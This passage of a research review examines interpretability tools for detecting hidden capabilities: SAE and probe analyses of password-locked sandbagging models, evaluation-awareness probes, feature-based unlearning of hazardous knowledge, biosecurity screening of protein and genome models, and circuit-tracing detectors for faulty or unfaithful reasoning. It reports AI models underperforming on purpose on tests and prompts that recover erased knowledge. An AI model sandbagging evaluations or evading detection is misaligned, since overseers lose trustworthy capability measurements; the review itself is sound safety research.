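The baseline came from a few simple exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France. The harmless Maple looked suspicious against this baseline, but no longer did when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set of conversations. A poor baseline can also hide a sandbagger, because the conversation score is subtracted from the test score. A model that scores 3 on a test and 1 in conversation has an adjusted score of 2. If it were equally deceptive in conversation, both scores would be 3 and the adjusted score would be zero.

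The probes also failed in noughts and crosses, where Cedar's deception scores tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. Oak's probe did not mislead the blue team, however, because the team had checked whether instructing a model to underperform raised its scores, and found that it did not for Oak.

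After the game, the researchers trained new probes on examples of instructed sandbagging. These did about as well as the deception probes. They fired on Cedar during capture-the-flag exercises and noughts and crosses, but not during the reasoning problems, where Cedar was also underperforming. They also missed Oak.

### What the SAEs added

The blue team never tried SAEs, because training one for every model would have taken too long. Taylor and colleagues tried them afterwards, when they already knew which models were concealing capabilities. They used Goodfire's SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 65,536 features. Cedar and Oak were both trained from that model, so the researchers applied the same SAE to them, a common shortcut when the extra training is fairly light. They did not analyse the three harmless models, which came from other original models.

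They first gave the original Llama, Cedar and Oak 100 ordinary requests and recorded the ten strongest features for each. The table shows how many times some of these features appeared. A dash means the feature was not among the ten most frequent for that model.

| Automatic label | Original Llama | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a programming error and its solution | – | 100 | 9 |
| Careful explanatory language with hedging | – | 68 | 99 |
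| The assistant should reject the user's request | – | – | 60 |
| Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | – | 81 | 35 |
| Step-by-step mathematical and logical reasoning | 20 | – | – |

The researchers thought that features for errors, hedging and refusal might have raised suspicion about Cedar and Oak. But a feature for Indonesian and Malay grammar, which has no obvious connection with sandbagging, was almost as prominent in Cedar. The extra training may simply have shifted the models' activations, so that an SAE trained on the original model described them badly. Oak sandbagged only on capture-the-flag exercises, so hedging and refusal features that fired on ordinary requests could not have been signs of sandbagging in progress. A harmless model with similar training and the same quirks might have looked much like Oak.

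The researchers also searched for features with relevant labels. One, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", fired more on Cedar's tests than on ordinary requests, and the gap was larger than in the unlocked Cedar or the original Llama. This difference depends heavily on the baseline, because the feature was about one unit weaker than normal when Cedar answered ordinary requests. Its unadjusted strength was not generally raised. For example, if two models both averaged 2 on a test, but the first averaged 2 on ordinary requests and the second averaged 1, only the second would appear to have a raised score.

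The feature's strength corresponded only weakly to how much Cedar was sandbagging. It was also not among Cedar's strongest features, so an auditor who inspected only those would not have found it. Oak's adjusted score was higher than the original Llama's but about the same with and without the password, so the score probably reflected some effect of Oak's training other than the underperformance.

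The unmodified Llama was the clearest example of how a false alarm could arise. On the capability tests, its strongest feature had a label about explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not openly refused anything. This feature was not among its top 20 on ordinary requests, so an auditor could easily have concluded that the model was holding back on tests. The feature was also absent from Cedar's ten strongest, so this measure made the unmodified model, which was not holding back, look more suspicious than Cedar.

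Taylor and colleagues were "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team, which would not have had the original or unlocked models for comparison. As a stronger test, they suggest suppressing a suspicious feature and seeing whether the model's score rises.

It is also unclear how well Cedar and Oak represent models that might sandbag for their own reasons. Both learned to imitate a weaker model directly, and may have had no concept of themselves as failing on purpose. A model that reasons about fooling its evaluators might have clearer features for doing so, or it might be harder to detect. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which tested SAEs and other tools on 1-billion-parameter Gemma models, reports that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can find a planted behaviour. Results from two models with similar training are therefore limited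 evidence either way.

### Features for recognising a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could deliberately underperform only on tests. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this distinction in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. For their preferred probe, they asked the model whether it was being evaluated and took the average difference between its activations on the answers "yes" and "no". They used this difference as a direction for scoring other prompts. On a standard set of test and real-use prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a classifier that used only the prompt's length.

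The signal is common in other models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports linear probes on 35 open models, with AUROCs as high as 0.86. The probes usually worked best on a layer just before the middle of the network. But such a probe may partly detect the style of a test. Nguyen and colleagues found that prompts with more structure and formatting tended to look like tests, and that their probe misclassified some mathematics questions from real users because they resembled exam questions.

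Many models may recognise a test and still do their best on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with AUROCs above 0.7. The strength of this internal signal did not necessarily predict whether a model would mention the test or behave differently. Cedar did not need to recognise a test to underperform, because it did so whenever its password was missing.

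Nguyen and colleagues also tried to undo sandbagging, in what is probably the closest experiment to an SAE test on hazardous knowledge. They gave Llama 1,000 WMDP questions, of which 347 concerned biology, 111 chemistry and 542 cybersecurity. It answered 58.6 percent correctly when it tried and 15.6 percent when they told it to underperform. They then steered it with 15 of Goodfire's SAE features, five of them related to deception, sandbagging or tests, and measured

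recovery = (accuracy after steering − 15.6) ÷ (58.6 − 15.6)

The accuracy figures in this table follow from that formula.

| Change | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with linear probes | under 5% | under 18% |
| Steering with the best SAE feature | 25% | about 26% |
| Steering with a feature for Japanese emoticons | 22% | about 25% |
| Adding text to the prompt that implied real use | 83% | about 51% |

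The features related to deception and tests generally did better than those for truthfulness and expertise. But the best feature raised the model only to about 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing on WMDP's four-option questions, and an unrelated emoticon feature did almost as well. Steering may have disrupted the model's deliberate errors without restoring its knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues call the result ambiguous, since the features might only have added "more targeted noise".

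This sandbagging was detectable without interpretability tools because a score of 15.6 percent is well below chance. A model can score that low only if it often knows the right answer and avoids it. Cedar was harder to catch because it copied a weaker model's natural mistakes.

### Removing knowledge by editing features

If researchers could find the features that hold a piece of hazardous knowledge, switching them off should remove that knowledge from the model. Success would suggest that researchers could use the same features to check whether a model has the knowledge.

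Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this with WMDP's biology questions and two small Gemma models in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). They first had to establish what the models knew. The older model, Gemma 2B, answered 44 percent of the 1,273 questions correctly, but some of those answers would have been guesses, so they put the four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the 172 questions it answered correctly every time.

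One feature fired on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. The researchers studied its effect on the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the feature to zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. When they forced it to about −20, the model became equally confident in a wrong answer. The model evidently did not need the feature to answer, so the feature's activation on the question was not good evidence that the model knew the answer.

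Farrell and colleagues used 10 to 20 features to suppress a significant share of the biology answers in the newer model, Gemma 2 2B. The side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, an established method that retrains some of the model's weights. They also tested whether the features' directions mattered by pushing the model in random directions whenever the biology features fired. Random directions worked much less well than the real ones in Gemma 2 2B, but about as well in the older model. In the older model, the features may have only detected biology questions, with any strong disturbance being enough to spoil the answers.

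Steering with SAE features leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, where a different prompt may still reach it. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) tested this on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Steering reduced accuracy to about 30 percent, but accuracy rose to between 33 and 42 percent when the researchers disguised the questions, put them in a story or role-play, or told the model to ignore its instructions. The paper's own method, which changes the weights, kept accuracy at or below 25 percent on all four kinds of rewritten question.

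PISCES, a method from Tel Aviv University, New York University and the University of Oxford, also edits the weights. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that an MLP block's output is a weighted sum

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where the strengths aᵢ change with the text, but each vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers stored in the model. The team uses an SAE to break each vᵢ into features. It identifies the features for a concept by looking at which words they make the model more or less likely to produce, then reverses those features and rebuilds vᵢ without them.

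PISCES comes closer to an inventory of what a model has stored, because its search does not depend on finding a prompt that elicits the knowledge. Across 11 concepts, it reduced accuracy on questions about the target concept to 14.3 percent of its original level in Gemma 2 2B and 7.7 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. It also damaged related knowledge less than four other methods did.

However, much of the knowledge survived. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained the edited models on text about each concept, after removing any passages that contained the answers to their questions. Accuracy returned to 51.5 percent of its original level in Gemma and 65.4 percent in Llama. The other methods did worse in Llama, with accuracy returning to between 93 and 103 percent. An auditor's inventory of these edited models would therefore list as lost some knowledge that a little training could restore.

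PISCES is also limited to erasing what the SAE has captured. It worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball. It worked less well for uranium, which had no clear features but matters more to a safety auditor.

Whether a feature exists for some piece of knowledge can depend on the size of the dictionary. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught small models facts about invented authors, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. They then suppressed the features most specific to one author and computed

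selectivity = increase in error on that author ÷ increase in error on the others

In GPT-2 Large, average selectivity was 1.08 with about 4,000 features and 5.52 with about 64,000, where 1 means that the features were no more important to the chosen author than to the rest. An auditor with the smaller dictionary would have found almost nothing specific to the chosen author, even though the model knew about that author. In GPT-2 Small, selectivity fell slightly with more features, from 2.34 to 2.03. Hatua and colleagues warn that their edits are not certified deletion and that the facts might still be recovered. They leave testing on WMDP to future work.

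### What nobody appears to have tested

No independent study appears to have used an SAE or circuit tracing to estimate whether a language model has a dangerous biological, chemical or cyber capability and then checked the estimate against the model's true ability. Bricken and colleagues built classifiers for biological weapons prompts, but these detect what a user asks for rather than what the model can do. SAE research on hazardous protein designs concerns a different kind of model.

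Biology has been studied the most in language models, but Farrell and colleagues chose questions that the model could already answer and tried to suppress the answers. Cybersecurity has been studied in similar experiments with WMDP questions and through Oak's underperformance on capture-the-flag exercises. Chemistry has the least evidence. The steering experiment by Nguyen and colleagues included 111 chemistry questions, but they were only part of a combined score. Multiple-choice questions are also a weak test of dangerous capabilities, because answering them is much easier than planning and carrying out an attack.

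Some newer work on hidden abilities examines models' internals without SAEs. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a search for the attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) involved in sandbagging. The method compares a model's internal activity when it is sandbagging with its activity when it is more honest. Because an auditor would not know a locked model's password, the researchers get the more honest activity by writing the start of the model's response, which partly restores the hidden ability. The aim is still to bring out an ability so that an ordinary test can measure it.

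Models like Cedar allow a direct test of SAEs, because the password reveals their true score. Auditors who did not know the password could use SAE features to predict how much each model's score would rise when unlocked. To measure the false positive rate, the test would also need harmless models that had similar training but actually lack the knowledge. The analysis of Cedar and Oak did not include such models, so it could not measure that rate.

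## What has been tried on models that design proteins or read genomes?

Researchers have tried safety detectors on protein and DNA models only on a small scale. Two projects that began at the same hackathon in 2026 looked for signs of biological hazards in the models' activations. Linear probes found useful signals in both. SAE features helped in some tests and hurt in others. Neither project tested its detector in a working screening system.

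### Why resemblance is not enough

Companies that make DNA to order are a natural place to check for dangerous designs, because a protein designed on a computer is harmless until somebody has the DNA to produce it. These companies compare orders with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other controlled sequences, and set aside close matches for review, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

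Screening nucleic acid synthesis orders against known hazards works only if a hazardous sequence resembles a known one. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function depends heavily on that shape, so two proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI software to redesign proteins of concern and found that existing screening tools could not reliably detect the results. The tools' developers then updated them. An earlier account of the project, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the updated tools detected an average of 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their function.

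Those variants might not have worked. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made redesigned versions of safe proteins in the laboratory. The redesigned proteins could lose their activity even when their predicted shapes closely matched the original. The researchers concluded that current software could not yet reliably preserve a protein's activity while also evading screening.

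The problem will probably grow as design software improves. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) found that the updated tools still worked well overall, but flagged fewer sequences as their resemblance to natural proteins decreased. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the developers of a different screening tool also expect advances in protein design to gradually weaken their system.

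Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, therefore want screening to predict what a protein does. They point out that a screener doesn't need to know everything the protein does, but only needs enough evidence to rule out particular harmful functions. A small classifier could do this for one type of toxin, perhaps with a protein model's activations as input. Wittmann and colleagues write that no screening tool of this kind is yet "operationally deployable".

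### SAEBER and VFUSE

In *SAEBER*, Yu (2026) trained SAEs on two open models, RFdiffusion3 and RoseTTAFold3, during the weekend hackathon. RFdiffusion3 designs proteins by gradually turning noise into a structure, and RoseTTAFold3 predicts how a given sequence will fold. Yu and Olson (2026) developed the project into a workshop paper, *VFUSE*. Yu works at Raft Bioworks, and Olson is independent.

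The main dataset had 275 proteins, each 100 to 300 amino acids long. The hazardous ones came from SafeProtein, a collection for testing the safety of protein models, and the harmless ones from the public database UniProt. Yu matched the two groups by length so that a classifier could not simply learn that one group was longer. (*VFUSE* describes the data as 275 pairs, but its five test groups add up to 275 proteins.)

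Yu recorded the folding model's activations as it folded each sequence. For the design model, Yu added a little noise to each protein's known structure and had the model remove it. This was meant to imitate designing a similar protein from scratch, but the results stayed close to known proteins, so the experiment did not include the unfamiliar designs that make screening difficult.

Each activation had 768 numbers, and each SAE had 12,288 features, of which about 80 fired at a time. The reconstructions accounted for 96.9 percent of the variance. Yu averaged the activations or feature strengths over each protein's amino acids and, for the design model, also over the steps of the process, to get one list of numbers per protein. Logistic regression then separated hazardous proteins from harmless ones.

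Related proteins make this kind of test too easy. A classifier trained on one snake toxin and tested on a close relative can recognise the family without having learned anything about toxicity. Yu therefore also grouped proteins by sequence similarity and kept each group entirely in either the training data or the test data. The table gives the average AUROC over five such splits, and over five random splits for comparison. Blocks are the models' layers. The last two rows use a second dataset, which *VFUSE* added.

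| Model and data | Raw, relatives kept together | SAE, relatives kept together | Raw, random split | SAE, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design model, block 6 | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.722 | 0.717 |
| Design model, block 8 | 0.718 | 0.699 | 0.785 | 0.759 |
| Design model, block 12 | 0.763 | 0.817 | 0.863 | 0.877 |
| Folding model, block 12 | 0.738 | 0.706 | 0.777 | 0.771 |
| Folding model, block 16 | 0.776 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.774 |
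| Folding model, block 12, ToxinPred3 | 0.807 | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.851 |
| Folding model, block 16, ToxinPred3 | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.835 |

Yu and Olson emphasise block 12 of the design model, where SAE features raised AUROC by 0.054 over raw activations. They suggest that this layer mixes many structural concepts and that the SAE separates them. But the SAE probe's AUROC varied much more than that across the five splits, from 0.717 to 0.982, and each score came from only 54 to 59 proteins. Comparing the two probes on each split would be more informative, but the paper reports results by split only for the SAE probe. On the same 275 proteins, raw activations did better at three of the other four blocks.

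The ToxinPred3 results are somewhat stronger evidence for SAE features, because that dataset has 1,200 sequences and the features were ahead at both blocks. The dataset contains no protein structures, so the researchers could not use it with the design model. Overall, the results roughly match those for language models, where SAE features sometimes beat a linear probe, but not consistently.

Yu excluded viral proteins from the harmless group but included some in the hazardous group, such as one from the monkeypox virus. A probe could therefore also gain accuracy by recognising viral proteins in general, most of which are not hazardous on their own. Keeping related proteins together would not fully prevent this. Including harmless proteins from viruses and venomous animals would make the test harder and more useful.

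### Individual features and existing classifiers

The researchers also scored each SAE feature separately. After they corrected for testing thousands of features, about 340 differed significantly between the two groups at block 12 of the design model, compared with about 70 at block 6. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.819. It fired most strongly on three amino acids in a single coil of a viper neurotoxin, both in the original run and when they repeated it.

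The abstract of *VFUSE* describes features that fire "only on hazardous designs", with an AUROC of up to 0.84. At 0.84, a randomly chosen harmless protein outscored a randomly chosen hazardous one about 16 percent of the time. The feature scores also came from the full dataset, with no protein families held out. If several related toxins activate the same feature, the statistical test counts each one as independent evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

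The AUROCs reported for existing sequence-only classifiers are 0.84 (VF-Pred), 0.86 (VirulentPred) and 0.92 (DTVF). The best SAE probe scored 0.877 on random splits. Yu and Olson call this competitive, but note that the datasets differ and the comparison is not fair. When they kept related sequences on the same side of the split, the probe scored 0.817.

A much simpler method may do as well. Khan (2025), in *SafeBench-Seq*, used 427 toxins, also from SafeProtein, and 427 harmless proteins. The classifiers used basic measurements such as the share of each amino acid, the protein's weight and its electric charge. When related proteins were kept on the same side of the train-test split, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.919. Khan left out viral proteins and allowed test proteins to resemble the training proteins somewhat more closely, so this is not a direct comparison either. The result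 is also puzzling, because amino acid shares alone and length alone each scored close to 0.5, although nearly all the other measurements can be calculated from those two.

Khan also reports that the best classifier caught only 12 percent of the toxins at a false positive rate of 1 percent. This figure matters more to a screening company than AUROC does, and *VFUSE* doesn't report it. The test set had only 146 proteins, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 30 percent. Even so, the result shows that an AUROC above 0.9 doesn't guarantee a usable screen.

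*VFUSE* also includes a first attempt to test whether a direction associated with hazard affects what the design model produces. The team pushed the model's activations in that direction and scored the resulting sequences with DTVF, but the scores did not change. The researchers suspect that the model had too few steps left for the push to take effect, or that the method for obtaining sequences hid any change. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the model uses this direction when it designs a protein.

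### Probes on a genome model

Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. The team included researchers from the John Innes Centre and Imperial College London. Their main aim was to monitor samples that contain DNA from many organisms, not to screen DNA orders.

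They began with antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive drugs. They collected 2,229 resistance genes from bacteria found in chicken guts and on human skin, and paired each with another gene from the same genome, usually of similar length and chemical composition. This is a better control than Yu's because a probe cannot succeed just by recognising the organism. They then trained probes on Evo 2's activations at layer 26.

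| Task | Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance genes | Linear | 0.888 |
| Resistance genes | Attention | 0.977 |
| Resistance genes, simulated short reads | Linear | 0.898 |
| Bacterial virulence genes | Linear | 0.833 |
| AI-generated DNA, labelled by prompt | Linear | 0.599 |

The attention probe did better than the linear one, which gives every DNA letter in a region equal weight. But the two were also trained on different labels, so attention may not explain the whole improvement. Without further training, the linear probe ranked short reads, the fragments that sequencing machines produce, about as well as whole regions.

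The team split the data into training and test sets by genome, or by species in the virulence test, but did not keep each gene family in only one set. Bacteria of different species often carry closely related resistance genes, so a probe could have trained on a near-copy of a test gene. Searching a sequence database already finds near-copies well. The high scores show that Evo 2's activations distinguish known resistance genes from other genes, but not that a probe would recognise a new type of resistance.

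The AI-generated sequences could have tested something closer to that, but their labels were too uncertain because each described the natural DNA used to prompt an earlier Evo model rather than the function of the generated sequence. The probe's F1 was 0.663, slightly below the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging everything. Guntoro and colleagues point out that the generated genes may not have had the expected function, in which case the probe could not have found it.

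The team used a ready-made 32,768-feature SAE from Goodfire and the Arc Institute. They averaged each feature's activity over each stretch of DNA and looked for large differences between groups. Two features were more active on genes for resistance to macrolides, a class of antibiotics, than on other resistance genes.

The team used the same data to choose these features and to display their activity, so they present the features as candidates and give no detection score. The features also stood out on short reads, but those reads were simulated from genes in the same collection, so they do not independently confirm the result. On short reads, the SAE's reconstruction error was about 25 percent of the error from replacing every activation with zeros. The researchers found the probes more consistent, but note that the comparison favoured the probes because they, unlike the SAE, had been trained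 on this kind of data.

### What a human screener would gain

The best SAE result in *VFUSE* came from a design model working from known structures. A screening company receives only a DNA sequence, so to use such a detector it would have to predict the structure first. A monitor inside the design software could act earlier, but anyone can download RFdiffusion3, so a malicious user could run it without the monitor.

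Abel and colleagues argue that a function-based tool should be tested on data that come from different groups of organisms, have little similarity to the training data in sequence or structure, and include synthetic sequences with measured functions. Neither project meets this standard. Yu and Olson separated proteins by sequence, but proteins with dissimilar sequences can share a structure. Both projects also took their labels from known hazards, so they could not measure performance on hazards missing from every database.

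If a detector passed such tests, feature-level explanations could help the experts who review flagged orders. A database match names the known hazard that an order resembles, but a classifier's score for an unfamiliar protein comes with no explanation. A feature might highlight a few amino acids as resembling the active site of a family of toxins. The reviewer could then check whether those amino acids sit together in the predicted structure, and whether the protein has the other parts it would need to work. This could make false alarms quicker to dismiss.

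An SAE isn't needed to show which part of a sequence a probe's score comes from. In an example from the Evo 2 study, both probes' scores came mainly from the stretch of DNA containing the resistance gene. An SAE could mainly help by naming what the model has detected, but the hazard projects have not yet done this. Yu had no time to label the features in *SAEBER* and warned that labelling them takes a great deal of expert work. *VFUSE* shows which proteins activate its leading features but not what those features mean.

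Automatic labels may reduce that work. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an SAE for a large protein language model, with a machine-written biological description for each of the SAE's 16,384 features. Feature strengths for 6.8 billion proteins are public, so a reviewer could look up natural proteins that activate the same feature. The study concerns enzymes in general, not hazards. Researchers could test whether such descriptions help by giving reviewers the same flagged orders with and without them, then comparing speed and accuracy. The test should include some wrong descriptions, since a plausible but mistaken one could persuade a reviewer to approve a dangerous order.

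## Has circuit tracing been used as a detector?

Researchers have built a few detectors from attribution graphs, mostly to find mistakes in a model's reasoning or code. The best-known one did much better than linear probes in the paper that introduced it, but it raised many false alarms and worked poorly on types of problem missing from its training data. Studies of jailbreaks have used graphs to explain particular attacks more than to detect new ones.

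### How an attribution graph works

Anthropic's Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). After replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders and running a prompt, a researcher freezes the attention patterns at the values they took on that prompt, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. As Yang and colleagues explain, the model is then linear around that prompt, so each feature's score is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. Each contribution is an edge in the graph, and its size is

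contribution of s to t = zₛ × (dₛ · wₜ)

where zₛ is the strength of the source feature s, dₛ is the direction it writes in, and wₜ holds the encoder weights of the target feature t. The part in brackets is the connection weight. (A full calculation also includes the effect of the frozen attention and rescaling between the two layers.)

The researcher also adds error nodes, which hold the transcoders' reconstruction errors. These nodes make the totals match the original model on that prompt, but nobody knows what the nodes represent.

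Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One of its features promotes the word "Austin" and has encoder weights (0.8, −0.1). It receives three contributions:

| Source | Strength | Direction | Connection weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for Texas | 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Feature for Oklahoma | 2 | (0, 1) | −0.1 | 2 × −0.1 = −0.2 |
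| Error node | | (1.25, 0) | | 1.0 |

The total is 2.0, and half of it comes from the error node. "The model thought of Texas, so it said Austin" is therefore only a partial explanation. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, measure this problem across a whole graph with

η = absolute contributions from error nodes ÷ absolute contributions from features

In the example, η is 1.0 ÷ (1.2 + 0.2), or about 0.71.

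Real graphs have too many edges to read, so researchers prune them, often keeping the parts that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. They then group features with similar roles, usually by hand, and propose an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

The last step is to test the graph's explanation by changing a feature and running the model again. According to the graph, removing the Texas feature should lower the target's score from 2.0 to 0.8. The actual change may differ because attention patterns can shift once the researcher stops holding them fixed.

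### A detector for wrong reasoning steps

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a circuit-based detector. The work is not independent, because all five authors were at Meta, which made the model they studied, although Zhao was an intern there and was also at the University of Edinburgh.

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) is a method for checking each step of a model's written reasoning. The researchers trained a transcoder with 131,072 features for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the model solve logic expressions made of "true" and "false", arithmetic expressions, and word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions.

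A larger Llama model labelled each step as right or wrong. For the logic and arithmetic problems, a program also checked the steps, and the researchers kept only the steps where both agreed. They discarded every step after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation that uses a wrong number from an earlier step should count as right. Of the remaining steps, 0.2 percent were wrong in the logic problems, 1.2 percent in arithmetic and 6.6 percent in the word problems.

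For each step, the researchers built a graph at the last token using *circuit-tracer*, an open library developed by two Anthropic fellows. They reduced each graph to statistics, including how many features were active and in which layers, how much influence came from error nodes, how densely the nodes were connected, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. A classifier made of many small decision trees used these statistics to predict whether the step was wrong. The table gives AUROC on test data.

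| Detector | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Logistic regression on the same graph statistics | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Best method using only the model's output scores | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

CRV outperformed every method it was compared with on all three tasks. Logistic regression worked about as well as decision trees, so the advantage over the linear probe must have come mainly from the graph statistics rather than a more sophisticated classifier.

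The probes were suspiciously weak, however. On logic and word problems, the best linear probe used the token embeddings, which represent the words before any layer has processed them. A probe that works best on the raw words probably isn't detecting faulty reasoning. The researchers averaged each step's activations over all its tokens and also tried the last token alone, which did slightly worse, but they didn't include an attention probe in the comparison. The whole dataset also had only about 250 wrong logic steps, so a probe with thousands of weights could easily have overfitted.

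It is also unclear how much the graphs contributed. When Zhao and colleagues removed the statistics about the graph's shape, AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. Removing the statistics about the strength and influence of individual nodes lowered it to 0.88. A classifier that used the transcoder features without a graph might have captured much of the same signal, but the main comparison did not include one.

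The false positive rates were too high for a working monitor. CRV had to flag 37 percent of the correct arithmetic steps to catch 95 percent of the wrong ones. About 120 of every 10,000 steps would be wrong. CRV would catch 114 of those but also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only about 3 percent of its warnings would be right. The false positive rate was close to 80 percent on the other two tasks.

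CRV could sometimes predict a mistake before it appeared. With graphs drawn at the end of the previous step, its AUROC was 0.86 on arithmetic and 0.70 on word problems. Part of that signal could reflect problem difficulty, because the model made far more mistakes on longer expressions. But difficulty does not fully explain CRV's performance with graphs drawn after the step, where CRV still outperformed the other methods on arithmetic problems of the same length.

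### Different tasks, different errors

If faulty reasoning had a common signature, a detector trained on one kind of problem should work on another. CRV mostly failed this test:

| Training data | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Logic only | | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic only | 0.62 | | 0.57 |
| Word problems only | 0.46 | 0.55 | |
| All three tasks | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

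Two of the scores are worse than guessing. Even the detector trained on arithmetic did worse on arithmetic word problems than a simple measure of the model's output scores. Training on all three tasks largely solved the problem, but that requires labelled mistakes from every task the detector will cover.

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct mistakes. In one case, the model was calculating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied by 7 too early, right after adding 5 and 9. The graph showed a strongly active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In another case, they fixed an error by strengthening a feature.

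These interventions show that graphs can help locate a cause, but two hand-picked successes give little evidence of how often that works. Also, suppressing multiplication helps only when somebody already knows that multiplying is the mistake. Zhao and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that CRV takes too much computation to be a practical verifier.

### Faulty code and misleading explanations

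He et al. applied almost the same method as the Meta study to computer code, using Google's Gemma-2-2B with ready-made transcoders. Their detector judged code line by line, with labels from GPT-4o. Most of the team are at universities, but Zhao was also a joint first author of this study, so it isn't fully independent of the Meta one.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java. The best competing methods scored between 0.51 and 0.59, but none of them was a probe trained on labelled lines. Transfer was again weak, with scores between 0.53 and 0.62 when the detector was trained on one programming language and tested on another.

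The two studies also differ on what errors look like. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph statistics for word problems, the wrong steps formed a dense group within a wider spread of correct ones. For code, He and colleagues describe correct lines as often forming the dense group, although they call their result consistent with the earlier one. In both plots, correct and incorrect cases overlap heavily, which helps explain the false alarms.

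In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, a university team (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect unfaithful reasoning, a problem closer to deception. Written reasoning is unfaithful when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, for example when the model settles on an answer and then invents a justification. The team's detector, CIE-Scorer, compares a summary of the model's circuits with a summary of the activations for the sentences the model wrote, and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

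Tracing every token of a long argument takes a lot of computing resources, so the team chose a few tokens from each sentence, looking for places where the model was uncertain and a different word would have changed what followed. This cut peak memory use to about half that of CRV, which ran out of memory on two of the four datasets even with an 80-gigabyte GPU.

CIE-Scorer classified between 69 and 78 percent of the reasoning samples correctly, depending on the dataset. A language model that judged the text alone got between 53 and 74 percent right. The gap in F1 was smaller. On a set of logic questions, CIE-Scorer had an F1 of 60.8 percent and the language model had 59.4 percent.

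That comparison favours the circuit method, CIE-Scorer, because it was trained on labelled examples and nearly all the other methods were not. Comparing it with a classifier trained on the same examples using only ordinary activations would have better tested whether the circuits helped. The labels are also uncertain, because human annotators could not observe the model's true reasoning and had to judge faithfulness from visible signs such as gaps in the argument. CIE-Scorer transferred well between some of the datasets but usually transferred poorly to or from mathematics.

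### Why graphs are hard to use for monitoring

Each graph covers a single prompt, so a monitor needs a new one for every decision it checks. The time this takes varies widely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) processed 500 pairs of prompts in 23 minutes, or between one and two seconds per graph. But their transcoders had only 4,096 features each, and their graphs covered at most the first ten layers of the model. Mazur and colleagues needed an average of 46 minutes per graph for the image generator FLUX.1[dev] and 23 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

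Freezing the attention patterns could also hide how some jailbreaks work. If an attack drew the model's attention away from a dangerous word, the graph would show that little information arrived from that word, but not why.

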